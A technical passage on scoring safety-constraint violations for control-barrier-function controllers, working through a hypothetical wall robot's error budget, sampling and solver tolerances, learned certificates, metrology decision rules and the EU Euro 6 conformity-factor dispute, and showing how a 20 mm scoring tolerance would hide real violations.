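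Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, start from a barrier function that is already trained and calculate how dense the samples must be. They define h with the opposite sign. In the convention used here, their condition for forward invariance is

r ≤ (s + (1 − a) · d) / (L_h · L_f)

where r is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest sample, s is the slack at the samples, and a is the fraction of h that the machine may use up in one step. L_h and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of h and of the machine's motion over one step. The formula applies separately to each band of states, and d is the smallest value of h in the band.

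Suppose the wall robot's state is just its gap, so that L_h = 1, and that a difference of 1 mm in the gap can grow to at most 2 mm in one step, so that L_f = 2. Take a = 0.02 and a slack of 2 mm. At the limit, where d = 0, every state must lie within 1 mm of a sample. States at least 100 mm inside the limit need only lie within 50 mm of one, because the robot cannot cross the limit from there in one step even if the condition is somewhat worse between samples. Mulagaleti and Del Prete save samples by spacing them more widely in this region.

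Suppose the developers drop the Lipschitz term and use a grid that leaves some states 10 mm from the nearest sample. The condition can hold at every grid point with its 2 mm of slack, but the margin can still fall by up to 2 × 10 = 20 mm between points. A robot that is inside the limit at the start of a step could then end the step 18 mm too close to the wall, and the check doesn't limit what happens after that. The 37 shallow episodes in the wall test went no deeper than this, so a 20 mm scoring tolerance would also exclude the evidence that the proof might have a gap.

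Even with the term in place, the result depends on the Lipschitz constants. Strong and colleagues assume a known upper bound for the machine's motion and point to methods that estimate one from data. If the estimate is too low, the term is too small to close the gaps. If it is far too high, the grid needs too many points to check. Covering a range of 1 m to within 1 mm takes 500 points for one state variable, but a uniform grid with 500 points along each of six variables has more than 10¹⁶ points. Strong and colleagues demonstrate their method on systems with two state variables. When a report on a machine with more variables says that the developers checked the barrier condition "on a grid", readers should ask for the spacing, the slack and the Lipschitz constants.

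## Working out how large a deviation model error, sampling and sensor noise can explain

To attribute slight violations to differences between the robot and its model, the wall robot's developers need a value for the guarantee allowance m. They can calculate one with an error budget, which gives the deepest violation these differences could cause if each stayed within a stated limit. They should finish the budget before the test, because anyone who knows that most violations were 3 to 18 mm deep can easily choose error limits that add up to 18 mm.

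### From separate errors to one depth

The developers start by listing everything that can make the machine move differently from the model. These usually include sensor error, motors that don't deliver the commanded speed, the time between updates, the tolerance of any numerical solver, and errors in learned components.

Each entry needs an upper limit and some evidence for it. For a sensor, a calibration record is enough. For motors, the developers can log both commanded and actual speeds in separate runs and compare them. This comparison revealed the delay in Alan and colleagues' truck.

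The limits come in different units, so the developers convert each one to the units of h, which is a length. An error in the measured gap is already a length. To convert a speed error, they account for how quickly the controller corrects deviations, since faster correction leaves deviations less time to grow. They then combine the lengths.

### The wall robot's 18 mm

In the wall test, the learned controller proposes a speed every 20 ms and a safety filter caps it. The filter applies the barrier condition to the measured h, so it limits the approach speed to α times that value. It uses the true limit of 0.50 m with no design margin, and α = 5 per second (an earlier illustration used α = 1). The range sensor is wrong by at most e = 8 mm. Wheel slip and motor lag change the robot's speed by at most d = 0.05 m/s.

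The sensor may read up to e too high, so the filter may permit an approach at α(h + e), where h is the true value. The disturbance can add d to that speed. In the worst case:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h + e) − d

Taking out the factor α gives

dh/dt ≥ −α(h + e + d/α)

The right-hand side reaches zero at h = −(e + d/α), and h can't fall below that point. Dividing 0.05 m/s by 5 per second gives 10 mm, so a robot that starts inside the limit always keeps

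h ≥ −(8 mm + 10 mm) = −18 mm

The allowance is therefore m = 18 mm. Comparing the retreat speed with the disturbance confirms this. When the robot is 18 mm too close, its sensor shows it at least 10 mm too close, so the filter commands a retreat at 50 mm/s or more, which cancels the worst disturbance.

This derivation assumes that the filter updates continuously, but it really holds each command for a period T of 20 ms. Let h₀ be the value of h at the latest update. Until the next one, the robot's speed toward the wall is at most α(h₀ + e) + d, which equals α(h₀ + m). After a time t:

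h + m ≥ (1 − αt)(h₀ + m)

Within one period, αt is at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, so the factor in front is at least 0.9. If h₀ + m was non-negative at the update, h + m remains non-negative until the next update, and the limit of −18 mm still holds.

The argument works as long as αT is at most 1, which means a period of up to 200 ms. If the period were 300 ms and the robot's top speed 1 m/s, the filter would permit the full 1 m/s at 0.70 m from the wall. The robot would then travel 0.30 m before the next update and end up 100 mm too close, even with perfect sensors and motors.

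The 37 shallow episodes of the wall test are all within the 18 mm that the listed errors can explain, though this does not show that those errors caused them. The three deep episodes are far outside that range. With the same sensor error, a depth of 60 mm would require a speed disturbance of at least 0.26 m/s, more than five times the assumed limit, and 110 mm would require at least 0.51 m/s. Either one of the limits is wrong or the list omits a source of error.

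Using the 18 mm as a design margin would restore the original limit but reduce the usable space. The robot would then stop 0.518 m from the wall without errors, and 0.536 m from it when both errors act in the other direction. It could no longer reliably reach a charging point 0.51 m from the wall, and a corridor with a wall on each side would lose 36 mm of usable width.

A larger α shrinks the speed term. With α = 10 per second, m falls to 13 mm, whereas with α = 1 it would be 58 mm. But a larger α also lets the robot approach faster and brake later, so its motors must respond more quickly.

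### Worst-case sum or root-sum-square

Adding 8 mm and 10 mm gives a worst-case sum of 18 mm. This allows for both errors reaching their limits at the same time, in the harmful direction, and staying there. It assumes only that each error stays within its limit, so it's the right choice for a guarantee that no violation is deeper than m.

Engineers often use a smaller figure, the root-sum-square:

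√(8² + 10²) ≈ 12.8 mm

This rule works because the variances of independent errors add. It applies if the errors are independent and centred on zero, and if the figures are standard deviations or the same multiple of them. The result is a typical spread, not an upper limit. Suppose 8 mm and 10 mm are each two standard deviations of a normally distributed error. At any one moment, the combined error then has a probability of about 2.3% of exceeding 12.8 mm in the harmful direction. A developer could use this to support a claim about the probability of a violation, but not a claim that the robot never goes deeper than 12.8 mm. If the two figures are hard limits instead, the combined error reaches 14.4 mm when both errors are at 80% of their limits.

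Errors are often not independent in practice. Heat, for example, may affect the range sensor and the motors at once. The effect of an error also depends on whether it is constant or random. A constant sensor error of 8 mm shifts the wall robot's stopping point by the full 8 mm. An error that changes at random with every reading mostly averages out, because each reading moves the robot by only a tenth of its error before the next one arrives. When the robot hovers at its stopping point, the standard deviation of its position is only about 23% of the sensor's. A data sheet that gives "±8 mm" without separating constant from random error is therefore not enough to work out how much the sensor affects the robot's position.

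Rounding up the limit on each error makes an evaluation more lenient, because a larger scoring tolerance excuses deeper violations. This is the opposite of its effect in design, where overestimating an error widens the margin and makes the robot more cautious.

### General bounds for sampling

Holding each command for 20 ms caused no violation for the wall robot, because the permitted speed falls in proportion to h and the robot changes speed at once. Most machines are more complicated, so developers turn to general theorems. These usually establish what control engineers call practical safety, meaning that violations may occur between updates but can be made as small as desired by updating fast enough.

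Bahati and colleagues derive how fast is fast enough. The trouble comes from the distance between the state for which the computer calculated the command and the state the machine has reached since. For a constant α, an allowance of m permits a distance of up to

αm / (Kλ)

Here K is the most the command can change per unit of change in the state, and λ is the most that a unit of command can change dh/dt. If the state moves no faster than B, the update period must satisfy

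T ≤ αm / (KλB)

For the wall robot, K is 5 per second, λ is 1 and B is its top speed of 1 m/s. With T = 20 ms, the formula gives m = 20 mm, although the direct calculation showed that sampling alone causes no violation. Both results are correct, because the theorem covers a robot that moves at top speed anywhere, including at the limit, where the filter permits only a few centimetres per second. A report that used this formula to justify a 20 mm tolerance would exclude violations that sampling can't have caused.

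The theorem also assumes that a slightly negative h means a short distance outside the safe set. If h is nearly flat there, a small m can correspond to a large distance past the limit, which is another reason to convert depths to millimetres.

Bahati and colleagues add a term to the command to remove the allowance. On the wall robot, this term would act like a design margin. They concede that the constants in their formula for the update period are difficult to find in practice, and offer an alternative where the computer calculates a new command whenever the barrier condition is about to fail. In their simulation of one car following another, the original controller crossed the limit at every update rate shown when the following car started exactly at the limit.

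General bounds differ enormously in size. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compare them by two measures. The controller margin is the amount by which a method tightens the condition on the command. The physical margin is how far inside the limit the approach has to stop, so it is a design margin η in units of h. They calculated the physical margins for a simulated vehicle that drives around an obstacle with a radius of 10, in the simulation's own units:

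| Update period | Margin with the earlier method | With a tighter version of it | With the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

The figures in the two middle columns are the smallest that any tuning could approach. Even so, at the longest period the earlier method requires a margin too large to have any practical meaning. The tighter version's margin falls in proportion to the period. The new method's margin falls with the square of the period, because it depends only on how much the rate of change of h can vary while the computer holds the command. For the wall robot at a constant commanded speed, that rate doesn't vary, so the new method gives a margin of zero, which agrees with the direct calculation.

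Because of this difference, when Breeden and colleagues added a second obstacle that left a gap of 0.3, the vehicle got through with the new method but stopped with the best of the other methods.

### Errors in the estimated state

Many machines can't measure their state directly and have to estimate it, for instance from camera images. A measurement-robust barrier function handles this by requiring enough reserve in the barrier condition to cover every state that is consistent with the estimate. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, combine this idea with disturbances and sampling. If the estimate is wrong by at most e, and a disturbance changes dh/dt by at most d, the command has to satisfy the barrier condition with this much to spare:

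e(L₁ + L₂|u|) + d

L₁ bounds how quickly the parts of the condition that don't involve the command change with the state. L₂ bounds how quickly the command's effect on h changes with the state, and |u| is the size of the command. If L₂ isn't zero, a strong command needs more reserve than a gentle one, which can make an emergency manoeuvre harder to approve.

For the wall robot, L₁ is α, and L₂ is zero because a speed of 10 mm/s has the same effect on the gap everywhere. The reserve is 5 × 8 + 50 = 90 mm/s. Dividing by α converts this to a length of 18 mm, the same design margin as before.

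With sampling, the method replaces e with the distance between the estimate and the state at any moment before the next update. Oruganti and colleagues bound this distance by the worst-case sum e + T(B + d). The bound for the wall robot is 8 + 21 = 29 mm, which raises the design margin from 18 mm to 39 mm. The extra 21 mm again comes from assuming top speed at the limit. They recommend calculating which states the machine can reach within one period and using those instead.

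### Solver tolerances

Many safety filters find the nearest safe command by solving a small optimization problem at every step. The solver stops when the command meets the constraints to within a tolerance, so the command it returns may slightly violate the barrier condition.

Solvers' default tolerances vary widely. Gurobi, a commercial solver, accepts constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶ by default, according to its *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. OSQP, the open-source solver that Breeden and colleagues used for their filters, has default absolute and relative tolerances of 10⁻³, according to its *Solver settings*. The relative tolerance allows larger errors when the numbers in the problem are larger. PREDICT-EPFL's settings page for another solver, PIQP, gives 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹. Software that calls the solver may change these values. For example, CVXR, an interface for the programming language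 R, sets both OSQP tolerances to 10⁻⁵, according to its guide *Dealing with Solver-Specific Parameters*. A report should therefore give the tolerances used in the test as well as the solver's name.

The constraint in the wall robot's filter is a speed in metres per second. A shortfall of 0.001 m/s, divided by α, lets the robot go 0.2 mm deeper, and Gurobi's default tolerance lets it go 0.0002 mm deeper. Both are far too small to explain an 18 mm violation. But the tolerances are absolute, so their physical size depends on the programmer's choice of units, as Gurobi stresses. If the program measured distances in units of 10 m, a tolerance of 0.001 would mean 0.01 m/s and let the robot go 2 mm deeper.

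OSQP also stops after 4,000 steps by default, even if it has not met its tolerance, and a controller with a deadline may have to stop it sooner. When the solver stops before meeting its tolerance, the tolerance does not limit the error. Developers should log the solver's status at every update and treat each unfinished solution as a fault outside the budget.

### Errors in learned components

A learned safety certificate can need an allowance far larger than its own error. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to rate each combination of state and command, so that the filter needs no model of the machine while it runs. The certificate requires the machine to keep, in each step, at least a fraction k of h, its remaining distance to the limit. (The paper writes β for k, which is unrelated to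 the β in the confidence level 1 − β.) The wall robot's filter has k = 1 − αT = 0.9.

Suppose the learned rating, expressed in units of h, is wrong by up to r. At some states the filter might then reject every command. To make sure that it always accepts at least one, He and colleagues loosen its threshold from zero to

r(1 + k)/(1 − k)

For k = 0.9 the factor is 1.9/0.1 = 19. A command that the filter accepts may have a true rating as bad as 19r + r = 20r, and the next state can be up to 0.9 times as bad as that, so the violation can reach 18r. A certificate error of 1 mm could therefore explain a violation of 18 mm, as much as the wall robot's sensor and speed errors together. To keep the original limit, the developers have to train the certificate for a limit 18r tighter. If they train it on the behaviour of an expert controller instead of on a known barrier function, the proof requires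 a limit 20r tighter.

The amplification occurs because, with k = 0.9, nine tenths of any deviation carry over into the next step, so an error that recurs at every step can build up to ten times its one-step effect. The wall robot's other errors build up in the same way, but their effect per step is smaller. An 8 mm sensor error moves the robot by 0.8 mm per step and the speed disturbance by 1 mm, and these build up to the 8 mm and 10 mm in the budget. The certificate's error counts in full at every step, once in the loosened threshold and again in the rating itself.

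He and colleagues avoid most of the amplification in their simulated vehicle by choosing k = 0.1. With an error of 0.083, the formula requires a tightening of 0.18, and they use 0.2. At k = 0.9, the same error would require 1.66. The vehicle's permitted speeds run from 0 to 1, so no speed would satisfy the tightened limits. A small k, however, lets the vehicle use up 90% of its remaining distance in a single step. The error of 0.083 is not certain, because they checked it at the training samples and inferred with high confidence that it holds elsewhere. They give no error limit for a version of the certificate trained by trial and error, so its error can't be included in an error budget.

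Another common learned component is a network that imitates a predictive controller, because solving the original optimization problem at every step takes too long. The budget then needs the largest difference between the two controllers' commands. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, bound it by

q + (L_c + L_n)s

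where q is the largest difference at any training state, s is the distance to the nearest training state, and L_c and L_n are the Lipschitz constants of the original controller and the network. The nearest training state must also lie in a region where the original controller's commands vary smoothly.

They applied this to a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables, where the command is the concentration of one ingredient in the feed. They allowed the commands to differ by up to 0.05 mol/L, a tenth of the command's range. With q = 0.01 and Lipschitz constants of about 3.15 and 3.5, every state had to lie within 0.006 mol/L of a training state, which required 6.4 million training states. Halving that distance would require about 16 times as many, according to the scaling rule in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025). In 100 test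 runs with 16,000 evaluated states, the reactor never violated a constraint, and the commands differed by at most 0.00086 mol/L.

The designer needs the larger number, 0.05, because the guarantee has to cover states that no test visited, but it is about 58 times too large for explaining a violation. If the reactor had broken a limit, the evaluator could have run both controllers on the recorded states and used the actual difference. The 0.05 also depends partly on an estimate, because Alsmeier and colleagues measured the original controller's Lipschitz constant at 10,000 states and didn't prove a bound on it.

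The difference in commands still has to be converted to a deviation in the state. Alsmeier and colleagues do this by adding up its effects over the controller's prediction horizon. In their second example, a drone that moves up and down, the permitted thrust error of 3 newtons shifts the state by up to 0.15 per step, and an existing deviation can grow by 5% per step. The allowance reaches 9.4 after 29 steps, and tightening the constraints by that much removes 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the velocity range. The wall robot's deviations shrink by a tenth per step because its filter corrects them. The drone calculation doesn't include corrective feedback, and Alsmeier and colleagues note that a design with it might need much less tightening.

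### When a small error has a large effect

The wall robot's budget holds only if the robot can correct its deviations. At a depth of 18 mm, it has to reverse at 50 mm/s against a disturbance of the same size. Suppose its motors could reverse at only 40 mm/s. With a disturbance of 39 mm/s, the maximum depth would be 8 + 7.8 = 15.8 mm. If the disturbance rose to 50 mm/s, the robot would keep drifting toward the wall at 10 mm/s for as long as the disturbance lasted, or 200 mm in a 20-second episode. The budget should therefore state the speed or force the machine needs to correct its deviations.

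Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, found a threshold of this kind in a simulated car driven close to the limit of its tyres' grip. A learned safety filter had to keep the car on a track. One of its inputs was the assumed friction coefficient, roughly the greatest force a tyre can exert on the road divided by the load it carries. Sahin and colleagues varied the true and assumed values separately and ran 30 trials of each combination.

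The car stayed on the track in every trial when the assumed and true values differed by no more than about 0.10. With a true value of 0.92, violations occurred in 40% of trials when the assumed value was 0.20 too low and in 43% when it was 0.20 too high. At a difference of 0.30, roughly 90% of trials had violations, whether the assumed value was too low or too high. Developers who tested only differences of up to 0.10 would have seen no violations, and a straight-line extrapolation from those tests would have predicted none at 0.20.

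Assuming too little grip was also unsafe. The filter then intervened more often, and its cautious commands could take the car off the track when the tyres gripped better than assumed. On a more slippery surface, though, assuming too much grip led to violations more often than assuming too little. With a true value of 0.72, violations occurred in 73% of trials when the assumed value was 0.92 and in 17% when it was 0.52.

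The study gives violation rates but not depths, because each simulated run ended as soon as the car crossed the edge. The results still rule out a fixed conversion from friction error to violations, such as a set percentage for every 0.01 of error. Sahin and colleagues also tested the filter on a full-size car, on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.92. The car stayed on the track with assumed values from 0.80 to 1.00. They didn't try 0.72 or 1.12, the values at which violations began in the simulation. When a machine works this close to its physical limits, developers need to test it with errors larger than the budget assumes, to find out how much larger an error can get before the machine loses control. They can run these tests in simulation if using the real machine is too dangerous.

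## Separating the controller's sensor noise from the evaluator's measurement error

The wall robot steers by a range sensor, which contributes 8 mm of its 18 mm error budget. An error in that sensor can bring the robot too close to the wall. The evaluator scores the test with a separate instrument, and only an error in that instrument can leave doubt about whether the robot was too close. A developer who asks the evaluator to overlook shallow violations "because of sensor noise" is confusing the two instruments.

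### An explained violation is still a violation

Suppose the range sensor reads 8 mm too high, so the robot stops at a true gap of 0.492 m. The evaluator's instrument, which is accurate to within 2 mm, also shows about 0.492 m. The sensor error explains why the robot is too close, but only an error in the evaluator's measurement could cast doubt on whether it is. Similarly, a speedometer that reads low may explain why a driver was speeding, but it doesn't make the police radar reading less reliable.

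The controller's sensor error belongs in the guarantee allowance m. A 12 mm violation is within the 18 mm that the theorem permits, but the report should still count it as a violation of the 0.50 m limit. If the evaluator instead adds the 8 mm of sensor error to the scoring tolerance ε, the count will omit some episodes with violations, and readers can't tell that they happened.

Some evaluators have no separate instrument and score the test from the robot's own log. The same sensor error then causes the violation and hides it. The filter acts on the measured gap, so when the sensor reads 8 mm too high throughout, the robot stops 8 mm past the limit but the log shows it stopping at the limit. Only the speed disturbance can push the logged h below zero, by at most 10 mm, while the true depth can reach 18 mm. To be sure that the robot kept its distance of 0.5 m, the evaluator has to add the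 8 mm sensor error and require a logged gap of at least 0.508 m. A less accurate sensor would require a larger gap.

### Simulation leaves almost nothing to measure

In a simulation, the evaluator can read the robot's position directly from the program. Developers often add artificial noise to the readings that the controller receives, to make the test realistic. This noise can cause violations, but it adds no error to the evaluator's reading of the position.

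Two small errors remain, one from rounding and one from integration. A program that stores a gap of about 0.5 m as a 32-bit number rounds it by at most 0.00003 mm, and 64-bit numbers make this error far smaller. Integration error can be larger. It arises because the simulator advances the motion in short steps and approximates what happens within each one. For example, if a simulator with 1 ms steps assumes that the robot keeps the speed it had at the start of each step until that step ends, a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² for one second ends up 0.5 mm too far forward in the simulation. Better integration methods greatly reduce this error.

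An evaluator can estimate the integration error by repeating a run with half the step size. With the simple method just described, halving the step halves the error, so if the depth of a violation changes from 3.0 to 2.9 mm, the original figure was off by about 0.2 mm. An error of that size would justify a scoring tolerance of a fraction of a millimetre. A report that uses a 20 mm tolerance in a simulation should give some other justification for it.

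Whether the real robot would behave like the simulated one is a separate and often harder question. A simulation based on a poor model may overstate or understate the real robot's violations, but that doesn't justify deleting violations that occurred in the simulation.

### Decision rules for uncertain readings

On a real robot the evaluator's instrument does have an error that matters, and metrologists, who study measurement, have worked out how to deal with it. The standard reference is OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international bodies for metrology that is better known as JCGM 106. It separates the limit on the true value from the limit on the reading:

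- The **tolerance limit** is the limit that the true value has to meet. For the robot this is a gap of 0.50 m, or h = 0. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the scoring tolerance ε.
- The **acceptance limit** is the lowest reading that the evaluator accepts as a pass. (For a rule that sets a maximum, it is the highest.)
- The **guard band** is the interval between the two.

The evaluator makes a false acceptance by passing a robot that was really too close, and a false rejection by failing one that kept its distance. OIML calls the probabilities of these mistakes the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, after the people each mistake usually harms. In the wall test, a false acceptance harms the people who work near the robot, and a false rejection harms the developers.

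To calculate these risks, the evaluator needs the instrument's standard uncertainty u, which is the standard deviation of the true value around the reading. Laboratories often quote twice this figure, called the expanded uncertainty. Here the instrument's 2 mm is an expanded uncertainty, so u is 1 mm. Evaluators need to check which figure their own instruments' data sheets give, because a data sheet may list only an "accuracy" of 2 mm. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the British body that accredits laboratories, warns that readers could take such a figure for the error, the uncertainty or the resolution of the display.

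If the instrument reads y for h, the chance that the robot was within its limit is

Φ(y/u)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. For a reading of −1.5 mm, Φ(−1.5) is about 7%, so the chance of a true violation is about 93%. This calculation assumes that the evaluator has corrected all known offsets, that the remaining error follows a normal distribution, and that the evaluator knew very little about the true gap before taking the reading.

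The last assumption can change the result. Suppose earlier tests had shown that the robot's closest approach averages 5 mm inside the limit, with a standard deviation of 3 mm. Combining those results with the reading of −1.5 mm by Bayes' theorem lowers the chance of a true violation to about 81%. An evaluator who uses a prior like this should say where it came from, because a developer could choose an optimistic average.

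The decision rules differ in where they put the acceptance limit. Under simple acceptance, it is the same as the tolerance limit, so the robot passes if the reading of h is zero or more. The strict violation rate uses this rule. At a reading of exactly zero, either verdict has a 50% chance of being wrong. Laboratories therefore combine simple acceptance with a cap on the uncertainty. In one of UKAS's examples, a vehicle passes if its measured weight is below 2,200 kg and the expanded uncertainty is at most 100 kg.

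Guarded acceptance moves the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit. To call an episode safe with at most a 5% risk of being wrong, the evaluator needs a reading of at least +1.65 mm, because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.65 standard deviations below its mean. Many laboratories use a guard band of 2u, which here requires a reading of at least +2 mm and limits the risk to 2.3%.

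Guarded rejection moves the acceptance limit outside the permitted range. To state that the robot broke its limit, again with at most a 5% risk of being wrong, an evaluator needs a reading of −1.65 mm or lower. OIML illustrates the rule with speeding tickets. If the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

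The table applies these rules to a single reading from the wall test, and adds the 20 mm scoring tolerance:

| Rule | Lowest reading that passes | Largest chance that a pass is wrong | Largest chance that a fail is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 0 mm | 50% | 50% |
| Guarded acceptance | +1.65 mm | 5% | 95% |
| Guarded rejection | −1.65 mm | 95% | 5% |
| Scoring tolerance of 20 mm | −20 mm | almost 100% | almost 0% |

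These are the risks for a reading at the acceptance limit. They shrink as accepted readings fall further inside the limit and rejected readings fall further outside it. How often borderline readings occur depends on the machine. OIML points out that a production process that rarely makes items near the limit gives little opportunity for mistakes. A safety filter that lets the robot drive right up to its limit gives many more, because it produces many borderline readings.

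Using 1.65 also assumes that the evaluator knows u well. An evaluator who estimates u from only ten repeated measurements should use 1.83 instead, as OIML does in an example about testing for a banned steroid.

Taking the lowest of an episode's 1,000 readings can also make false alarms more likely. If the error varies at random from one reading to the next, a robot that stays exactly at its limit throughout the episode has a 74% chance of at least one reading of −3 mm or lower. The evaluator then has to average neighbouring readings or widen the guard band to about 3.9 mm. In the wall test, nearly all of the instrument's error is a small unknown offset that stays the same throughout, so taking the lowest reading doesn't add to it. Even the shallowest of the 40 violating episodes would be a false alarm only if that offset were at least 3 mm, which has a probability of about 0.13%.

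### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

All 40 violating episodes fail under simple acceptance, guarded acceptance and guarded rejection, because each contains a reading of −3 mm or lower. The 37 shallow ones pass only under the 20 mm scoring tolerance.

A scoring tolerance is a form of guarded rejection. The evaluator places the acceptance limit outside the tolerance limit, which gives the controller the benefit of the doubt. But with u = 1 mm, a measured violation 5 mm deep is almost certainly real, and one 20 mm deep even more so. For a 20 mm guard band to correspond to a 5% risk, the instrument would need a standard uncertainty of about 12 mm, which would make it worse than the robot's own sensor. With the actual instrument, a robot that came 18 mm too close would pass about 98% of the time.

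Giving the controller the benefit of the doubt is defensible when the evaluator is making an accusation. Someone who wants to withhold payment from a supplier or announce that a published theorem is false should have clear evidence of a violation. The evaluator should then set the tolerance before the test, based on the uncertainty of the scoring instrument. A pass under this rule means only that the evaluator couldn't prove a violation.

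A claim that the robot is safe reverses the burden of proof, because the developer must show that the robot stayed within the limit. Guarded rejection can't show this, since it doesn't count readings that are only slightly past the limit as violations. The guard band should instead sit on the safe side of the limit. Some of the 960 clean episodes might then no longer count as shown to be safe, because a lowest reading between 0 and +1.65 mm leaves too much doubt.

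An evaluator who doesn't want to favour either side can use three verdicts. UKAS describes rules with a pass, a fail, and a zone in between that calls for a retest. For the wall robot, readings of +1.65 mm or more would pass, readings of −1.65 mm or less would fail, and the rest would be undecided. A laboratory can usually retest the same item, but another run of the robot is a new episode and can't show what happened in the old one. The evaluator therefore has to report an episode in the middle zone as undecided unless a second instrument also recorded it.

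The same rules apply to a guarantee with an allowance. If h never falls below −18 mm under the theorem, the tolerance limit for testing the theorem is −18 mm, with a guard band on either side. A reading of −19.65 mm or lower contradicts the theorem at 5% risk, provided that its assumptions held, and a reading of −16.35 mm or higher shows agreement at the same risk. The evaluator then counts the controller's sensor noise once, in the 18 mm allowance, and the scoring instrument's error once, in the 1.65 mm guard band.

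### A dispute over car emissions

The European Union argued for a long time over a tolerance of this kind in its Euro 6 standard, which limits nitrogen oxides from diesel cars to 80 mg/km. Early Euro 6 diesels typically emitted 3 to 7 times as much on the road, according to *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018). The EU therefore added road tests with portable instruments, which are less exact than laboratory equipment, and multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor". The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) initially set this factor at 2.1, which allowed 168 mg/km, to let manufacturers adapt gradually. Only the later factor of 1.5, or 120 mg/km, was based on instrument error. Giechaskiel and colleagues, who worked for the Commission, trace its 50% margin to an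 initial estimate of 30%, made up of 10% for the instruments' general performance and 20% for drift during the test, which was then raised to allow for worst-case drift and large engines. The margin left out variation due to the route and the driving, which, like the robot's sensor noise, changes what actually happens rather than how well the evaluator can measure it.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court because they were less demanding than the Euro 6 limit. The cities won in 2018, according to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018). The judges held that the Commission had no power to change the limit. They added that, even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, a gap this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard. Germany, Hungary and the Commission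 appealed successfully. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to bring the case. The appeal judges therefore never decided whether the margin was justified.

Better evidence about the instruments did more to reduce the factor. Data from 2017 supported a margin of 24% to 43%, depending on the assumed drift, and the EU lowered the factor to 1.43. Scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre then checked the instruments every 10 to 20 minutes during road tests and did not find the worst-case drift behind the 43%, according to DieselNet's *JRC publishes assessment report on PEMS measurement uncertainty*. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) cites the centre's later reviews as its reason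 for cutting the margin again. The new factor is 1.10 (ICCT, 2022). It has applied to new types of car since September 2023 and to all new cars since September 2024, according to the UK government's *EM on an EU regulation to introduce Euro 6e emissions requirements* (2023). The allowance above the 80 mg/km limit has shrunk from 88 mg/km under the first factor to 8 mg/km.

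## What a tolerance removes from the record

A 20 mm scoring tolerance removes 37 episodes from the wall test. The violations in those episodes were shallow and, on average, brief, but the tolerance ε only compares the recorded depth with a fixed number. It doesn't account for how long a breach lasted, what happened between readings or what the controller commanded, so a much worse robot can get the same score or a better one.

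### Shallow violations that last

Suppose a calibration fault makes the robot stop 0.481 m from the wall and stay there for the whole 20 s. It is 19 mm too close at all 1,000 time steps, but the episode passes with ε = 20 mm. If the robot does this in every episode, its tolerance-adjusted violation rate is zero. Another robot that comes 21 mm too close for a single 20 ms step fails. Multiplying depth by duration gives 380 mm·s for the robot that passes and 0.42 mm·s for the one that fails, a ratio of about 900.

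The strict share of time steps clearly shows the fault, since it is 100% here and was 0.06% in the wall test. The longest unbroken run of violating steps also shows it, and doesn't shrink when the evaluator lengthens the episodes.

How long violations last depends on the constraint. Fan and colleagues measured this in 22,500 simulated episodes of robot arms working at a table (the LIBERO tasks) or in a kitchen (RoboCasa-365). When a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, the longest run above the limit typically lasted one control step (50 ms) on the table tasks and four steps in the kitchen. When the robot pushed a nearby object more than 5 mm out of place, the object typically stayed displaced for over two seconds.

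Some evaluators count a violation only if it lasts for some minimum time. This is a second tolerance, and it can exclude a brief impact, however hard. When Fan and colleagues rescored the same episodes and required a force violation to last at least two steps, they lost 64% of the force violations on the table tasks and 30% of those in the kitchen. They did this only to check how sensitive their results were, and continued to score peak force.

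### Tolerances in the units of h

For a round obstacle, designers often write the constraint function with squared distances, because this avoids a square root:

h = r² − R²

Here r is the robot's distance from the obstacle's centre and R is the radius it must stay outside. Suppose the evaluator sets ε = 0.01 m². To convert this to a depth, take the gradient of h, which is how fast h changes as the robot moves. It is 2r, or 2R at the limit, so a robot that goes a short distance s too far lowers h by about 2R·s. The tolerance therefore permits a depth of about

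s ≈ ε / (2R)

The leeway is about 10 mm at an obstacle of radius R = 0.5 m and 1 mm at one of radius R = 5 m. A robot that passes both obstacles in one episode therefore gets ten times as much leeway at the smaller obstacle, even though the report gives a single ε. For other constraint functions, the same approximation holds with the gradient's magnitude in place of 2R.

The approximation underestimates the depth for small obstacles. The exact depth is R − √(R² − ε), which for R = 0.11 m is 64 mm, more than half the radius. If R is 0.1 m or less, h never falls below −0.01 m², even at the obstacle's centre, so the evaluator would count no violation if the robot drove through the middle of a pole 20 cm thick.

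Readers should be suspicious of a tolerance with no unit, a tolerance in square metres, or one number applied to several different constraints. If the report states the formula for h, they can convert the tolerance themselves.

### Peaks between samples

A log contains readings at separate instants, and the robot may go deeper in between. If h is a at one reading and b at the next, and it cannot change faster than v, then its lowest value during the interval Δt is at least

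(a + b − vΔt) / 2

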